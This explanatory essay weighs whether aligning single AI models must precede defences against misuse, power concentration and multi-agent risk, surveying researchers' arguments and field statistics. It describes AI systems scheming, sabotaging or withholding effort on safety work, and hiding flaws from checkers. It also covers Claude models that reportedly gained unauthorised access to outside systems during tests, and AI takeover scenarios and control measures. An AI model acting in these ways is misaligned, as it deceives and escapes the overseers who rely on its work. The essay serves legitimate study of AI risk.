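# Is aligning individual AI models the bottleneck for every other AI risk?

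## What does it mean to say that aligning single models comes first?

AI safety research tries to prevent harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones. Much of the technical work aims to make a single AI system reliably try to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Some authors call this aim single-single or one-to-one alignment; a plainer name is single-model alignment.

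AI could also do great harm while serving its principal well, for example if people use it to build weapons or a small group uses it to seize a state. Defenders of single-model alignment reply that it still has to come first, because people can't rely on an AI to defend against such harms if they can't trust it, and because technical researchers are better suited to this work than to any other. On this view alignment is a bottleneck, meaning the step that limits the whole result, so improving other steps gains little until this one improves. Whether the view is right depends a good deal on what "alignment" covers and which of several claims its defender is making.

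### What counts as aligned

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano uses a deliberately narrow definition, in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what their employer wants. If the assistant buys apples because they believe the employer wants apples, they are aligned even if the employer wanted something else. Alignment in this sense is separate from competence. Andrew Critch makes the same distinction in an overview of research areas relevant to human survival, using "intent alignment" for a system that tries to do what someone wants and "impact alignment" for one that succeeds.

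Alignment is also separate from having good values, so an AI can be perfectly aligned with its principal and still do terrible things. In the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of the army. If the AI invades a neighbouring country as the dictator intended, it has not "gone rogue". It would go rogue by ignoring the dictator's instructions or refusing to hand the army back. If "aligned" means "good for humanity", it is almost trivially true that alignment solves the other problems, but with the narrow meaning that claim could turn out to be false.

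Authors also differ on whether alignment comes in degrees. Christiano's definition reads like a yes-or-no test. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that alignment need not be perfect to give excellent results, since a designer who knew enough could build in some tolerance for error. But it rejects the same optimism about AIs that are merely "partially" or "mostly" aligned, so in practice it sets a high threshold.

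Carlsmith uses a range of standards instead. The strictest is "complete alignment", where the AI fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. He doubts that anyone needs this. He counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents (AIs far better than any expert at nearly every cognitive task), have not lost control to rogue AIs, and can safely use the agents' main useful abilities. Such a solution may fail for even more capable systems. Developers who use it may also be unable to keep up with a reckless competitor.

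"First" could mean different things depending on whether alignment is a threshold or comes in degrees. If it is a threshold, people should delegate nothing important to an AI system before that point, where delegating means giving the system a task to carry out without a human doing or checking every step. If it comes in degrees, they can delegate some tasks much earlier than others.

### The other risks

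Misuse is when people use AI to cause harm on purpose, such as a doomsday cult using it to try to destroy the world. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make misuse harder to police because the developer no longer controls the copies. Power concentration is when a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a state or the world. These categories overlap, since an AI-assisted coup would be both.

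Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm from interactions among several AI systems or their principals, even if each system serves its principal. For example, trading programs can crash a market together even if they all follow their owners' instructions. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture. It doesn't require AIs to disobey anyone either. Carlsmith explicitly excludes voluntary transfers of power to AIs from his definition of "loss of control", but notes that they can still be bad.

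### Counting the humans and the AI systems

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They describe the relation between people and AI as delegation and classify it by the number of humans, then the number of AI systems. A shopkeeper who has one AI assistant order the stock is an example of single/single delegation. If the shopkeeper runs one system for ordering and another for pricing, and the two react to each other, the delegation is single/multi. If two business partners share one assistant and disagree about what to sell, it is multi/single. A street of competing shops, each with its own systems, is multi/multi. A "single human" can be an institution if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. They say it is an open question when an institution meets that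 condition.

Single-model alignment belongs to the single/single case, in which one party delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger accept that this is a natural place to begin, since making an AI do what even one person wants is hard in many domains. But they argue that more people or more systems will soon be involved, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Once one party can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups will have reason to reproduce the system's capabilities.

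The thesis does not show that the world would cope badly with many powerful systems. Critch and Krueger support the optimistic view with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As counterexamples, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they trace to competing investors' trading algorithms, and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged far behind the weapons. They decline to predict which precedent will hold, but conclude that, as a precaution, researchers should think through the multi/multi case in technical detail before the world needs the answers.

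Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, drew a coarser contrast in a comment on Critch's overview. She distinguished "atomic" alignment, which means getting one AI system to serve one user, from "social" alignment, which means getting all the world's AI systems together to serve society. These two kinds of alignment and the raw capability of AI each advance at their own speed. If atomic alignment falls behind capability, the most powerful systems serve no user at all and the future holds almost nothing of value to humans. If atomic alignment keeps pace but social alignment does not, a minority may gain absolute power and abuse it, or factions may go to war. Society at large benefits only if both keep pace. Kosoy ranked these outcomes from worst to best in that order, though she allowed that some versions of the second could be worse than the first.

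Kosoy's contrast bears more directly on what should come first than the ARCHES division does, because it is about a race rather than who is involved, but it leaves the answer open. Someone who expects atomic alignment to lag should work on that, while someone who expects it to arrive anyway, perhaps because companies need obedient products, should work on social alignment. Critch leaned towards thinking atomic alignment would arrive anyway, and Kosoy was less convinced.

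### Three claims that sound alike

"Alignment comes first" can mean at least three things:

1. Aligned AI would solve the other problems.
2. Nobody can solve the other problems without aligned AI.
3. Alignment is the best use of the next technical researcher.

The first claim would justify deferral, the policy of leaving a problem for later in the expectation that aligned AI will solve it (some authors call this punting). Carlsmith holds a moderate version of this claim. The benefit he cares about most is safe superintelligent help with the transition to advanced AI, including help with governance, coordination and designing the next generation of systems. Yet he says that solving alignment, in his sense, is "very much not enough" to prevent a later loss of control, because the actor who solves it might hold too small a share of overall power, or a rogue AI might already be loose.

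The second claim rests on the delegation argument, which is that people cannot entrust a defence to an untrustworthy AI. This claim can be true even if the first is false, because every good outcome might require aligned AI and a dictator might still own it. It is also possible that only the first claim is true. Aligned AI might be able to solve everything, but so might a treaty, AI systems with only narrow abilities, or biologically enhanced human researchers.

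The third claim, unlike the first two, is about what one more person would add. A vaccination campaign needs both doses and nurses. If the factory supplies a million doses a week and the nurses can give only 200,000, doubling the supply of doses would protect no additional people, because the nurses are the bottleneck.

A little algebra shows how the three claims fit together. Let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds, *b* the chance that everything else then goes well, and *c* the chance that things go well without aligned AI, for instance because governments agree not to build the most dangerous systems. The overall chance of a good outcome is

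*ab* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The first claim is that *b* is close to 1, and the second is that *c* is close to 0. If both are true, the whole expression is roughly *a*, and alignment is the bottleneck in the fullest sense. Both are needed. Suppose *c* is 0, so that aligned AI is strictly necessary, and *a* and *b* have the invented values 0.8 and 0.3. Raising *a* by five percentage points then adds 1.5 points to the overall chance, while raising *b* by five adds 4. If instead *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.9, aligned AI would solve everything, but alignment work would add little because the world would probably manage without it.

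Even the right values of *a*, *b* and *c* would not settle the third claim, because people differ in how much they can change each one. In the first example, a researcher who could raise *a* by fifteen points or *b* by five should still choose alignment, for a gain of 4.5 points rather than 4. Defenders often appeal to comparative advantage, which a person has in a task if doing it takes them away from less valuable work than it would anyone else. Critch rates several kinds of alignment research as much less helpful than their popularity suggests. The third claim also depends on how many people already do the work, since the first few researchers on a problem usually achieve more per person than the next few hundred.

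### How much of the research concerns single models?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that "the vast majority" of AI safety research has looked at a single AI system, often with a single human implicitly involved. Critch and Krueger said much the same in 2020. Both are judgements by people who know the field and want more work on the neglected part. The 2025 report supports its claim by listing well-known research agendas.

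The largest count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which was written to measure how far safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, all accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and ended up with 2,182 papers on AI safety. Of these, 761 were on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), 422 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 398 on alignment training, which together make up 72%. Multi-agent safety had 19 papers, just under 1%, and technical governance and policy had 28.

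The 72% overstates the share of work on single-model alignment, because red-teaming is often a defence against misuse and plenty of interpretability work has no direct bearing on a model's goals. Alignment training and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check) make up only about 23%. The 19 is also uncertain, because each paper received one main topic, and a paper about an attack on a group of interacting agents could easily be filed under red-teaming. The figure for governance leaves out 183 papers on governance and law that Silva and Oduro filed under AI ethics. The count covers only main conference tracks, which excludes workshops, preprints and company reports.

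AI companies also concentrated their safety and reliability research on alignment and on testing and evaluation, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers publications from January 2020 to March 2025. They consistently gave low priority to policy and to risks that appear after deployment, and work on the safety of AI agents was scarce.

Staff counts are rougher but include people who never publish at conferences. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025. It lists only two groups under multi-agent alignment, with 11 people between them, or roughly 2% of the total. These numbers are informed guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and the categories can also obscure relevant work. For example, David Krueger's group of 15 is listed under reinforcement-learning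 safety, although Krueger co-wrote ARCHES. The table accompanying *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts work more generously and includes six "multi-agent first" agendas, with staff estimates that add up to between 40 and 65. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and some researchers appear under more than one agenda, so the true headcount is probably lower.

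A sound figure for single-model research would require sorting the work by how many AI systems and how many principals it considers, and none of these counts does that. In all of them, though, technical work labelled multi-agent is a small minority, somewhere between one paper in a hundred and one researcher in ten. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts another 500 people outside technical research, in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. That group grew from about 100 in 2022, while the technical side only doubled from 300. A defender of the third claim can fairly point out that governance already has nearly half the field's staff, but that doesn't address the technical side of multi-agent risk, which has very few researchers.

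## Why would every other defence have to wait for aligned AI?

The claim that nobody can solve the other problems without aligned AI rests on an argument about delegation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The other risks will move too fast, or be too complex, for people to handle on their own.
2. Defence against them will therefore need a great deal of AI labour.
3. A misaligned AI that does this work may sabotage it, hold back effort, or use its position to seize power.
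4. So people have to align AI before they can build the other defences.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) gives a fairly complete version of this argument. The nonprofit, which studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, expects developers to find it increasingly hard to compete without leaving decisions to AIs. The AIs would eventually design their own successors, set strategy and deal with outside dangers, such as other developers' misaligned AIs, foreign adversaries, terrorists and a breakdown in the public's ability to tell what is true. They could do this safely only if they were not scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals) and did honest, competent work even where no human could check it.

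### Are the other risks too fast for people?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. By their figures, the computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements made after training added roughly another factor of three. Together these gains exceed thirtyfold a year, whereas the world's total research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI does a large share of the research, the growth rate of the total would be much closer to that of the AI part.

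A speed-up would be harmful because human thought and institutions would not keep pace. If they did, the same history would simply play out faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. They also give an example from the Covid pandemic, when nearly a month passed between the Pfizer vaccine's trial results and the US drug regulator's advisory meeting on its emergency approval. The regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

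In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano guessed that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in one to five years. That would leave very little time to notice a new danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

All of this assumes that development runs at full speed. Governments could slow it down, which would make the first premise much weaker. The acceleration would also be uneven, with the biggest gains in subjects such as mathematics and computer science and smaller ones wherever research depends on slow or expensive experiments. So the premise is more convincing for cyberattacks than for weapons that need laboratory testing.

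The defender faces a further difficulty, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thinking and institutional schedules to slow decisions even when leaders have superintelligent advisers. If a parliament takes three months to pass a law, a trustworthy AI that drafts the bill in a second saves only the drafting time. Aligned AI removes the delay only if people let it make the decision as well as do the analysis, which makes it even more important that the AI deserves their trust.

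### How much of the defence needs AI labour?

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* lists ways that AI could help protect the world against rogue AI. It could prove mathematically that important software has no security flaws, watch for AI systems operating where they shouldn't, and detect attempts to manipulate people. It could also speed up diagnostics and vaccines, help rivals find deals that suit both sides, and design chips that let inspectors verify what a data centre is doing. Most of these defences would also work against human attackers.

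Carlsmith's reason for urgency is a race between two feedback loops. In one, AI helps researchers build more capable AI, which helps them build still better AI. In the other, AI that is safe to use helps people make the next generation safe or hold back its development. If the first loop runs on AI labour and the second on human labour, he expects the first to outpace the second unless people restrain it heavily. Redwood Research thinks AIs about as clever as the best human experts might run more than thirty times faster than people, so a purely human defence would soon fall far behind.

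Another reason, Christiano told Filan, is that people may have no alternative to AI. Anyone who becomes uneasy about AI doing most of the world's work would have to find someone else to do it, and nobody else would be nearly as efficient. Anyone who opted out alone would lose to competitors who didn't.

But many defences need no AI labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest fitting indoor spaces with germ-killing ultraviolet light, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to track new pathogens. People can start on all of these now. They can also spread data centres across several democratic countries, which would make it harder for one group to gain control of them. The second premise holds much better for defences that must respond to new threats as they appear than for those that people can install in advance.

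### What a misaligned AI could do with the job

Carlsmith names three basic objections to using AI for safety work, and they match the dangers in the third premise quite closely. Suppose a government asks an AI to secure the software that runs its power grid.

The first danger is that nobody can tell good work from bad. The AI produces thousands of repairs that look sensible, the engineers approve them, and the grid is no safer. Carlsmith calls this an evaluation failure. The second is what he calls differential sabotage, where a power-seeking AI does most tasks well but leaves flaws in the work that would constrain it. The third is that an AI with enough access to protect the grid may also have enough to switch it off.

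Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if none of them were scheming. Alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise, so reviewers could miss mistakes that lead a developer to release a misaligned system in good faith.

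Christiano compares misaligned AIs to bad employees, except that there might be ten of them for every human. One dishonest employee can embezzle some money, but if nearly all the employees are working against the owner, they may take control of what the owner would need to replace them. He expects that without great care AIs would also be running most of the militaries that matter, so people might no longer be able to reverse the decision to use them.

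The third premise is the best supported of the three, but it only describes what an AI *may* do. The danger depends on the task and on the safeguards around it. Carlsmith thinks there could be a period when AIs are capable enough to help a great deal but restrictions still keep them from taking over.

The conclusion is also a little too strong. The premises show that an AI must be trustworthy enough for a job before anyone gives it that job, but not that people should delay work on the other defences until then. For example, governments can change their purchasing rules and train civil servants to use AI advice before a trustworthy AI exists, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. If they don't, that AI may go unused when it arrives.

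### Why a failure of alignment is different

Engineered pandemics and wars are catastrophes too, so people who call alignment the bottleneck need a reason to treat it differently. Their best reason is that AI is the tool people would use to repair the other failures.

If AI systems are working against their users, their vaccine designs, their diplomatic advice and their reports on whether they are trustworthy are all suspect at once. A second opinion from a copy of the same model does little good. Other failures can leave people with AI systems that still help. If terrorists release an engineered virus and the early-warning system misses it, many people may die, but AI systems can still design vaccines. If a treaty on autonomous weapons collapses, AI systems can still help diplomats look for a new one.

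Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, illustrates this with an imagined future model, GPT-7, which proposes a design for a more advanced AI. The design runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code and comes with a safety solution that no human can follow. The developers could ask GPT-7 whether the solution works, but they could not know whether it answered honestly. More generally, *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* treats alignment as a prerequisite for deploying any system.

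This argument seems right for misuse, provided enough people and institutions survive to use the tool. It gives much less reason to treat alignment differently from power concentration. If a small group uses obedient AI to seize a state, the AI still works, but everyone else can no longer use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control that too.

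People's own judgement could fail in a similar way. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that persuasive AI will make people so suspicious that they ignore good advice along with bad. Christiano is afraid that AI will change how people think about what they want, and that society will settle on values it would once have rejected. People would then be content with those values, and nobody outside would be there to notice the mistake. He considers this risk very similar to misalignment because in both cases humanity gets few chances to try again.

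### "Either it kills us or it fixes everything"

People often replace the argument above with a simpler one, which MacAskill and Moorhouse set out in order to criticise. On this view, if superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them. Either way, alignment is the only problem that anyone needs to prepare for.

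*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) discusses problems that would remain after alignment, including misuse, gradual disempowerment and the treatment of animals and digital minds. A commenter objected that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve all of these, while nobody could do anything about them if it were badly misaligned. Another participant replied that people use "alignment" to mean either an AI that works out what is ethical and acts on it, or an AI that does what people want. Nearly all the research, this participant said, is about the second kind, which wouldn't solve the remaining problems.

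That reply identifies the argument's main flaw. The first half is about alignment in Christiano's narrow sense, *obedience*, because the AI that takes over has stopped serving its principal. The second half needs *benevolence* towards humanity, either in the AI or in whoever commands it. The dictator's AI general in Carlsmith's example fits neither half, because it still obeys the dictator and neither of them is benevolent.

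The argument still fails if "aligned" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means obedient, the second half is false, because a dictator's obedient AI will not free anybody from the dictator. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators currently depend on supporters who might desert them, and that an army of loyal machines would end this dependence. If "aligned" means benevolent, the first half is false, because an AI that isn't benevolent may not try to take over and may simply follow orders, and then it matters a great deal who gives them.

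A defender could answer that researchers should aim for benevolence. That position is coherent, but it supports a different research programme from the one most alignment researchers are pursuing. It also raises the question of what the AI should be aligned with. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if its instructions are to uphold the US Constitution and obey the President, and the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. They accept that the choice of target is secondary in the sense that it makes no difference until somebody can align a powerful AI with any target, but the choice is still important.

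The argument also leaves out everything that happens before superintelligence arrives. People who want power could take over a country or an AI company with systems well short of superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this risk comes earlier than the risk of AIs seizing power on their own, since a takeover must be easier with help from willing humans who already hold some power. They agree that some problems can wait for aligned AI, but each needs its own argument for waiting.

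Christiano, a leading advocate of work on alignment, doesn't think every other defence has to wait for aligned AI. He told Filan that many future dangers, perhaps including wars, would belong to a civilisation run largely by AIs, and in that sense are not for people today to solve. But he said AI won't yet be competent enough to do much about the dangers of the early transition, so "a lot of the work falls to us".

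### The case that Christiano and Aschenbrenner actually make

Christiano's case for alignment is more modest than the delegation argument and in some ways harder to argue against. He made it in reply to Critch's overview of research areas. Critch saw two main uses for alignment research. It could serve as a metaphor for bringing the worldwide effects of AI into line with human survival, and it could help build powerful systems to make the world safer. Critch thought the second use came close to trying to take over the world.

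Christiano answered that alignment reduces risk directly. AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Giving developers better control over what their systems try to do reduces the risk of "AI competently doing stuff no one wants". He also rejected the idea that using aligned AI to make the world safer must mean taking over the world. Aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements, for example.

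He then asked Critch where the argument went wrong and offered some possible answers. Developers might get this control anyway, or might not release powerful AI until they have it. AI that does what developers want might not be much better than AI that doesn't, or other causes of harm might matter more. These are still the main objections to the argument, and all of them are empirical.

Critch and Christiano disagreed, among other things, about how companies respond to research that makes AI systems more reliable. Critch thought it was roughly right that a company releases a system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level, such as 90 out of 100. Research that gets the system to 90 in March instead of September then brings the release forward by six months, but the released system is no more reliable. Christiano found it more plausible that a company weighs reliability against speed,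 for example by releasing a system when its scores for the two add up to 150. Without the research, the company might release a system that scores 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. With it, the scores might be 90 and 60, so the public gets a slower but more reliable product.

They were discussing research on making AI robust in unfamiliar situations, but the same question arises for alignment. Critch's account fits faults that customers notice, because companies have to fix those before they can sell the product. It fits less well for an AI that behaves well only until it has the power to misbehave. Without alignment research, a company might miss that fault and release the system.

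The direct route gives people a reason to work on alignment but no reason to put off anything else, and Christiano never claimed otherwise. He called improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do. In 2021 he guessed that the risk of failing at alignment made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, taking into account the chance that people succeed. This made it one of the worst problems he knew of, but he thought it accounted for only a minority of the ways humanity would fall short of its potential.

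Aschenbrenner based his argument on how neglected alignment research was. In early 2023 he estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on its team for aligning superhuman systems. He thought hardly any of the 300 were working on the central difficulty. Developers were training their models on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and he expected this to fail once models did work that people couldn't judge. Yet he was optimistic that a serious effort could solve the problem, and wanted one on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

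This was a good argument for moving people from capability research to alignment, but a weak one for choosing alignment over other defences, because Aschenbrenner didn't compare how many people worked on each. If neglect were the only criterion, the 2025 staff counts would favour work on multi-agent risk.

Opinion on how hard alignment is has shifted since Aschenbrenner wrote. Some researchers now consider it mostly solved, a view that Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) disputes. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superhuman AI before moving to Anthropic, told Transformer that the problem being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved, and that people have to keep doing the work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given heavy investment in safety and the political will for international coordination.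 If he is right, progress on alignment depends partly on governance, which is one of the defences that was supposed to wait for aligned AI.

### Must people solve alignment without AI?

Alignment research is itself difficult and urgent, and people may not be able to do it without AI's help. If people can't trust a misaligned AI to defend a power grid, they probably shouldn't trust one to work on alignment either.

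Some people conclude that humans must make radical progress on alignment before AI labour is of any real use. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that plans to align AI step by step with the help of AI have "an ordering error". They think such plans assume at some point that somebody has solved alignment, without saying how. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went further and thought that humanity should find ways to enhance human minds before attempting the technical problem. On the book's companion site, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* adds that their worries don't depend on whether AI progress is fast or slow.

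This is the strictest version of "alignment first", but in practice the immediate bottleneck would be a political agreement to pause. Enhancing human minds would probably take a long time, and somebody would have to stop companies and governments from building superintelligence in the meantime. Technical work on today's models would contribute little.

Carlsmith rejects the view, although he takes the objections behind it seriously. He thinks AI labour will probably become the main source of progress in everything else, including capabilities, so alignment researchers who refuse to use it are likely to fall behind. He also doubts that the world will manage a long pause. He admits that AI help is the most dangerous tool available, but it is also the most powerful, and giving up on it now would mean discarding it before anyone has seriously tried to use it. He still wants as much restraint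 on capabilities as possible, because a hard problem will need the time.

He proposes getting round the ordering problem by starting with work that people can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he is most hopeful about research whose results people can test by experiment or verify with formal methods such as mathematical proof. If an AI claims that a new training method makes models lie less often, researchers can train a model that way and measure how often it lies, without having to trust the AI that suggested the method. Large amounts of such work could then help people automate the research that is harder to check.

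A commenter on the essay replied that capability research may be easier to automate. A company can measure its success in revenue, while success in alignment depends on human judgement, which may be faulty. If a capability project fails, the company loses only time and money and can try again, whereas a sufficiently bad alignment failure allows no second attempt. If this is a basic difference between the two kinds of research, no amount of effort will remove it.

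Bowkis and colleagues give the sceptics their best recent support. In the plan they examine, which starts much as Carlsmith suggests, developers confirm that their AI agents are not scheming, then use them to write code, run experiments and look for weaknesses in models. The difficulty is turning a mass of experimental results into a judgement about whether a new and more capable system is safe. No experiment settles that directly, because the new system may behave differently from every system that anyone has tested. The experiments could still be sound, so AI labour could be useful before humans have solved alignment, but the hardest part of the judgement may stay with people for longer than the rest.

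Redwood Research takes a position between the two camps, arguing that the first AIs to take over the work need not be perfectly aligned, as long as they are good enough to make their successors more trustworthy than themselves. It is fairly confident that something like this self-correcting process is possible, but unsure how hard it would be to start.

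## How well aligned must an AI be before it can do defensive work?

Redwood Research argues that the first AIs to take over important work only have to be good enough. If so, somebody has to decide how good that is, as employers do with people. They give a new cashier the till but not the safe, because a dishonest cashier could take at most a day's money and the evening count would show it. The same reasoning applies in principle to an AI that repairs software or looks for new viruses, so the standard should vary a good deal from job to job.

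### The sweet spot

Carlsmith describes an "AI for AI safety sweet spot", a stage of AI development when AIs are capable enough to radically improve the world's defences, if people can get them to do it, but are unable to disempower humanity, given the restrictions around them. People could get a great deal of help at this stage from AIs they have no reason to trust, because the second condition depends on what the AIs can do, regardless of what they want.

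Carlsmith calls the next zone the "spicy zone". There, AIs could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. The danger is greater if one AI could do it alone than if thousands would have to cooperate, and greater if there are many ways to do it. Carlsmith expects that restrictions alone won't be enough for superintelligent agents, whose motives will also have to be right. In his view, how well aligned AIs must be depends largely on which zone people are in.

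Better restrictions on AIs widen the sweet spot, and AIs can help build them. Each kind of work may also have its own sweet spot, since helping rivals negotiate may take less capability than doing alignment research. If governments and companies can slow AI down only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing so while AIs are in the sweet spot. During an earlier pause, AIs would be too weak to help much, and a later one would mean working with AIs that could take over. He doesn't think this case is decisive, because early pauses may make later ones easier to arrange, and because people who race toward danger while promising to stop at the last moment deserve some suspicion.

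He isn't sure that people will get to use a sweet spot. AIs may already be able to take over by the time they are really useful. Development may also move so fast that the sweet spot hardly matters, or people may fail to get good work out of the AIs during it. A commenter on the essay added that the most capable AI a company could use safely if it did everything right may be far more capable than any it could use safely in practice. The commenter also noted that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its limits.

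The worry that AIs will become dangerous at the same time as they become useful for defense is most serious in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. The worry is less serious for work like designing germ-killing lamps, since an AI can design better ones without getting much better at seizing power.

Some researchers think the world is comfortably on the safe side for now. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, told Transformer that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since models improve smoothly and cost a lot to build. Leike described current work as alignment "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet.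 The two views are compatible. If the world is still in the sweet spot, it will survive alignment failures, but that won't show that the same methods would work outside it.

### Work that people can check

Restrictions limit the damage an AI can do, but they don't make its work good. Somebody has to check the work, and this is much easier for some jobs than for others. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they check only whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual work, such as philosophy or futurism, they can do little except think about it, and they have a much worse record of agreeing on the right answer. Defences differ in the same way. Engineers can measure whether a filter removes more virus from the air, but until a crisis happens,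 people can only offer opinions on whether a treaty would hold.

Mathematical proof is the extreme case. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof that its research system had found using a non-public Anthropic model (PSI, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). The conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. The company also wrote out the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson admitted that he did not yet understand the proof, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it.

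The theorem would still be true even if the model had been scheming the whole time. Defenders could secure software the same way, by having an AI write a program together with a proof that the program has no flaws of a certain kind. But Lean checks a proof against a statement that somebody has written down. Mathematicians agree on what a famous conjecture means, whereas for a power grid's control software, somebody would have to spell out everything that "secure" means, and an attacker would look for whatever they left out.

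People may also end up relying on defences that nobody understands. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. That proof also had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by a human yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. By contrast, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) worked through the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, with some help from Anthropic's public models, and explained it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. A lack of understanding is more of a problem for a defence than for a theorem, which stays true regardless, because somebody has to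 notice when conditions change and the defence no longer applies.

Checking an AI's work also can't reveal what the AI held back, and Carlsmith lists this withholding among the dangers of using a scheming AI. An engineer can confirm a flaw the AI reports by running the program and watching it fail. But the engineer learns much less from a report that no flaws remain, because an AI that was hiding one for later would write the same thing.

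Anthropic has already used its models for defensive checking on a scale that people could not match. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person working full time and spending five minutes on each would have needed nearly 400 years.

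The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer that catches only half of incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The four were also alike, since they all happened in tests built by one outside partner, so they show little about how well Claude would spot a different kind of incident. Still, this job doesn't demand much alignment. If Claude missed an incident, Anthropic was no worse off than if nobody had looked, as long as it didn't treat the result as proof that nothing was there.

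### A million actions

Many defensive jobs involve a stream of small actions rather than one piece of work that people can inspect. Suppose an AI looks after a company's network and takes a million actions a month, of which one in 10,000 does some harm. A check that catches 95% of those 100 harmful actions would still miss five a month.

Five may be perfectly acceptable if the harm is a locked email account. If even one failure would be a disaster, what matters is the chance of having none. Without the check, and if each action is independent of the others, that chance is

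0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44,

which is zero for all practical purposes. With the check, the chance that an action does harm and gets through is 0.0001 × 0.05, or one in 200,000, and the chance of a clean month is still only about 0.7%. To have a 99% chance of a clean month with the same check, the company would need an AI that does harm about once in five million actions.

Some industries reach such standards. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* puts the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial aviation at about one in 16 million flights. An AI that caused harm in one of every 16 million actions would have about a 6% chance of causing harm at least once in a million unchecked actions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, thinks companies would have to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

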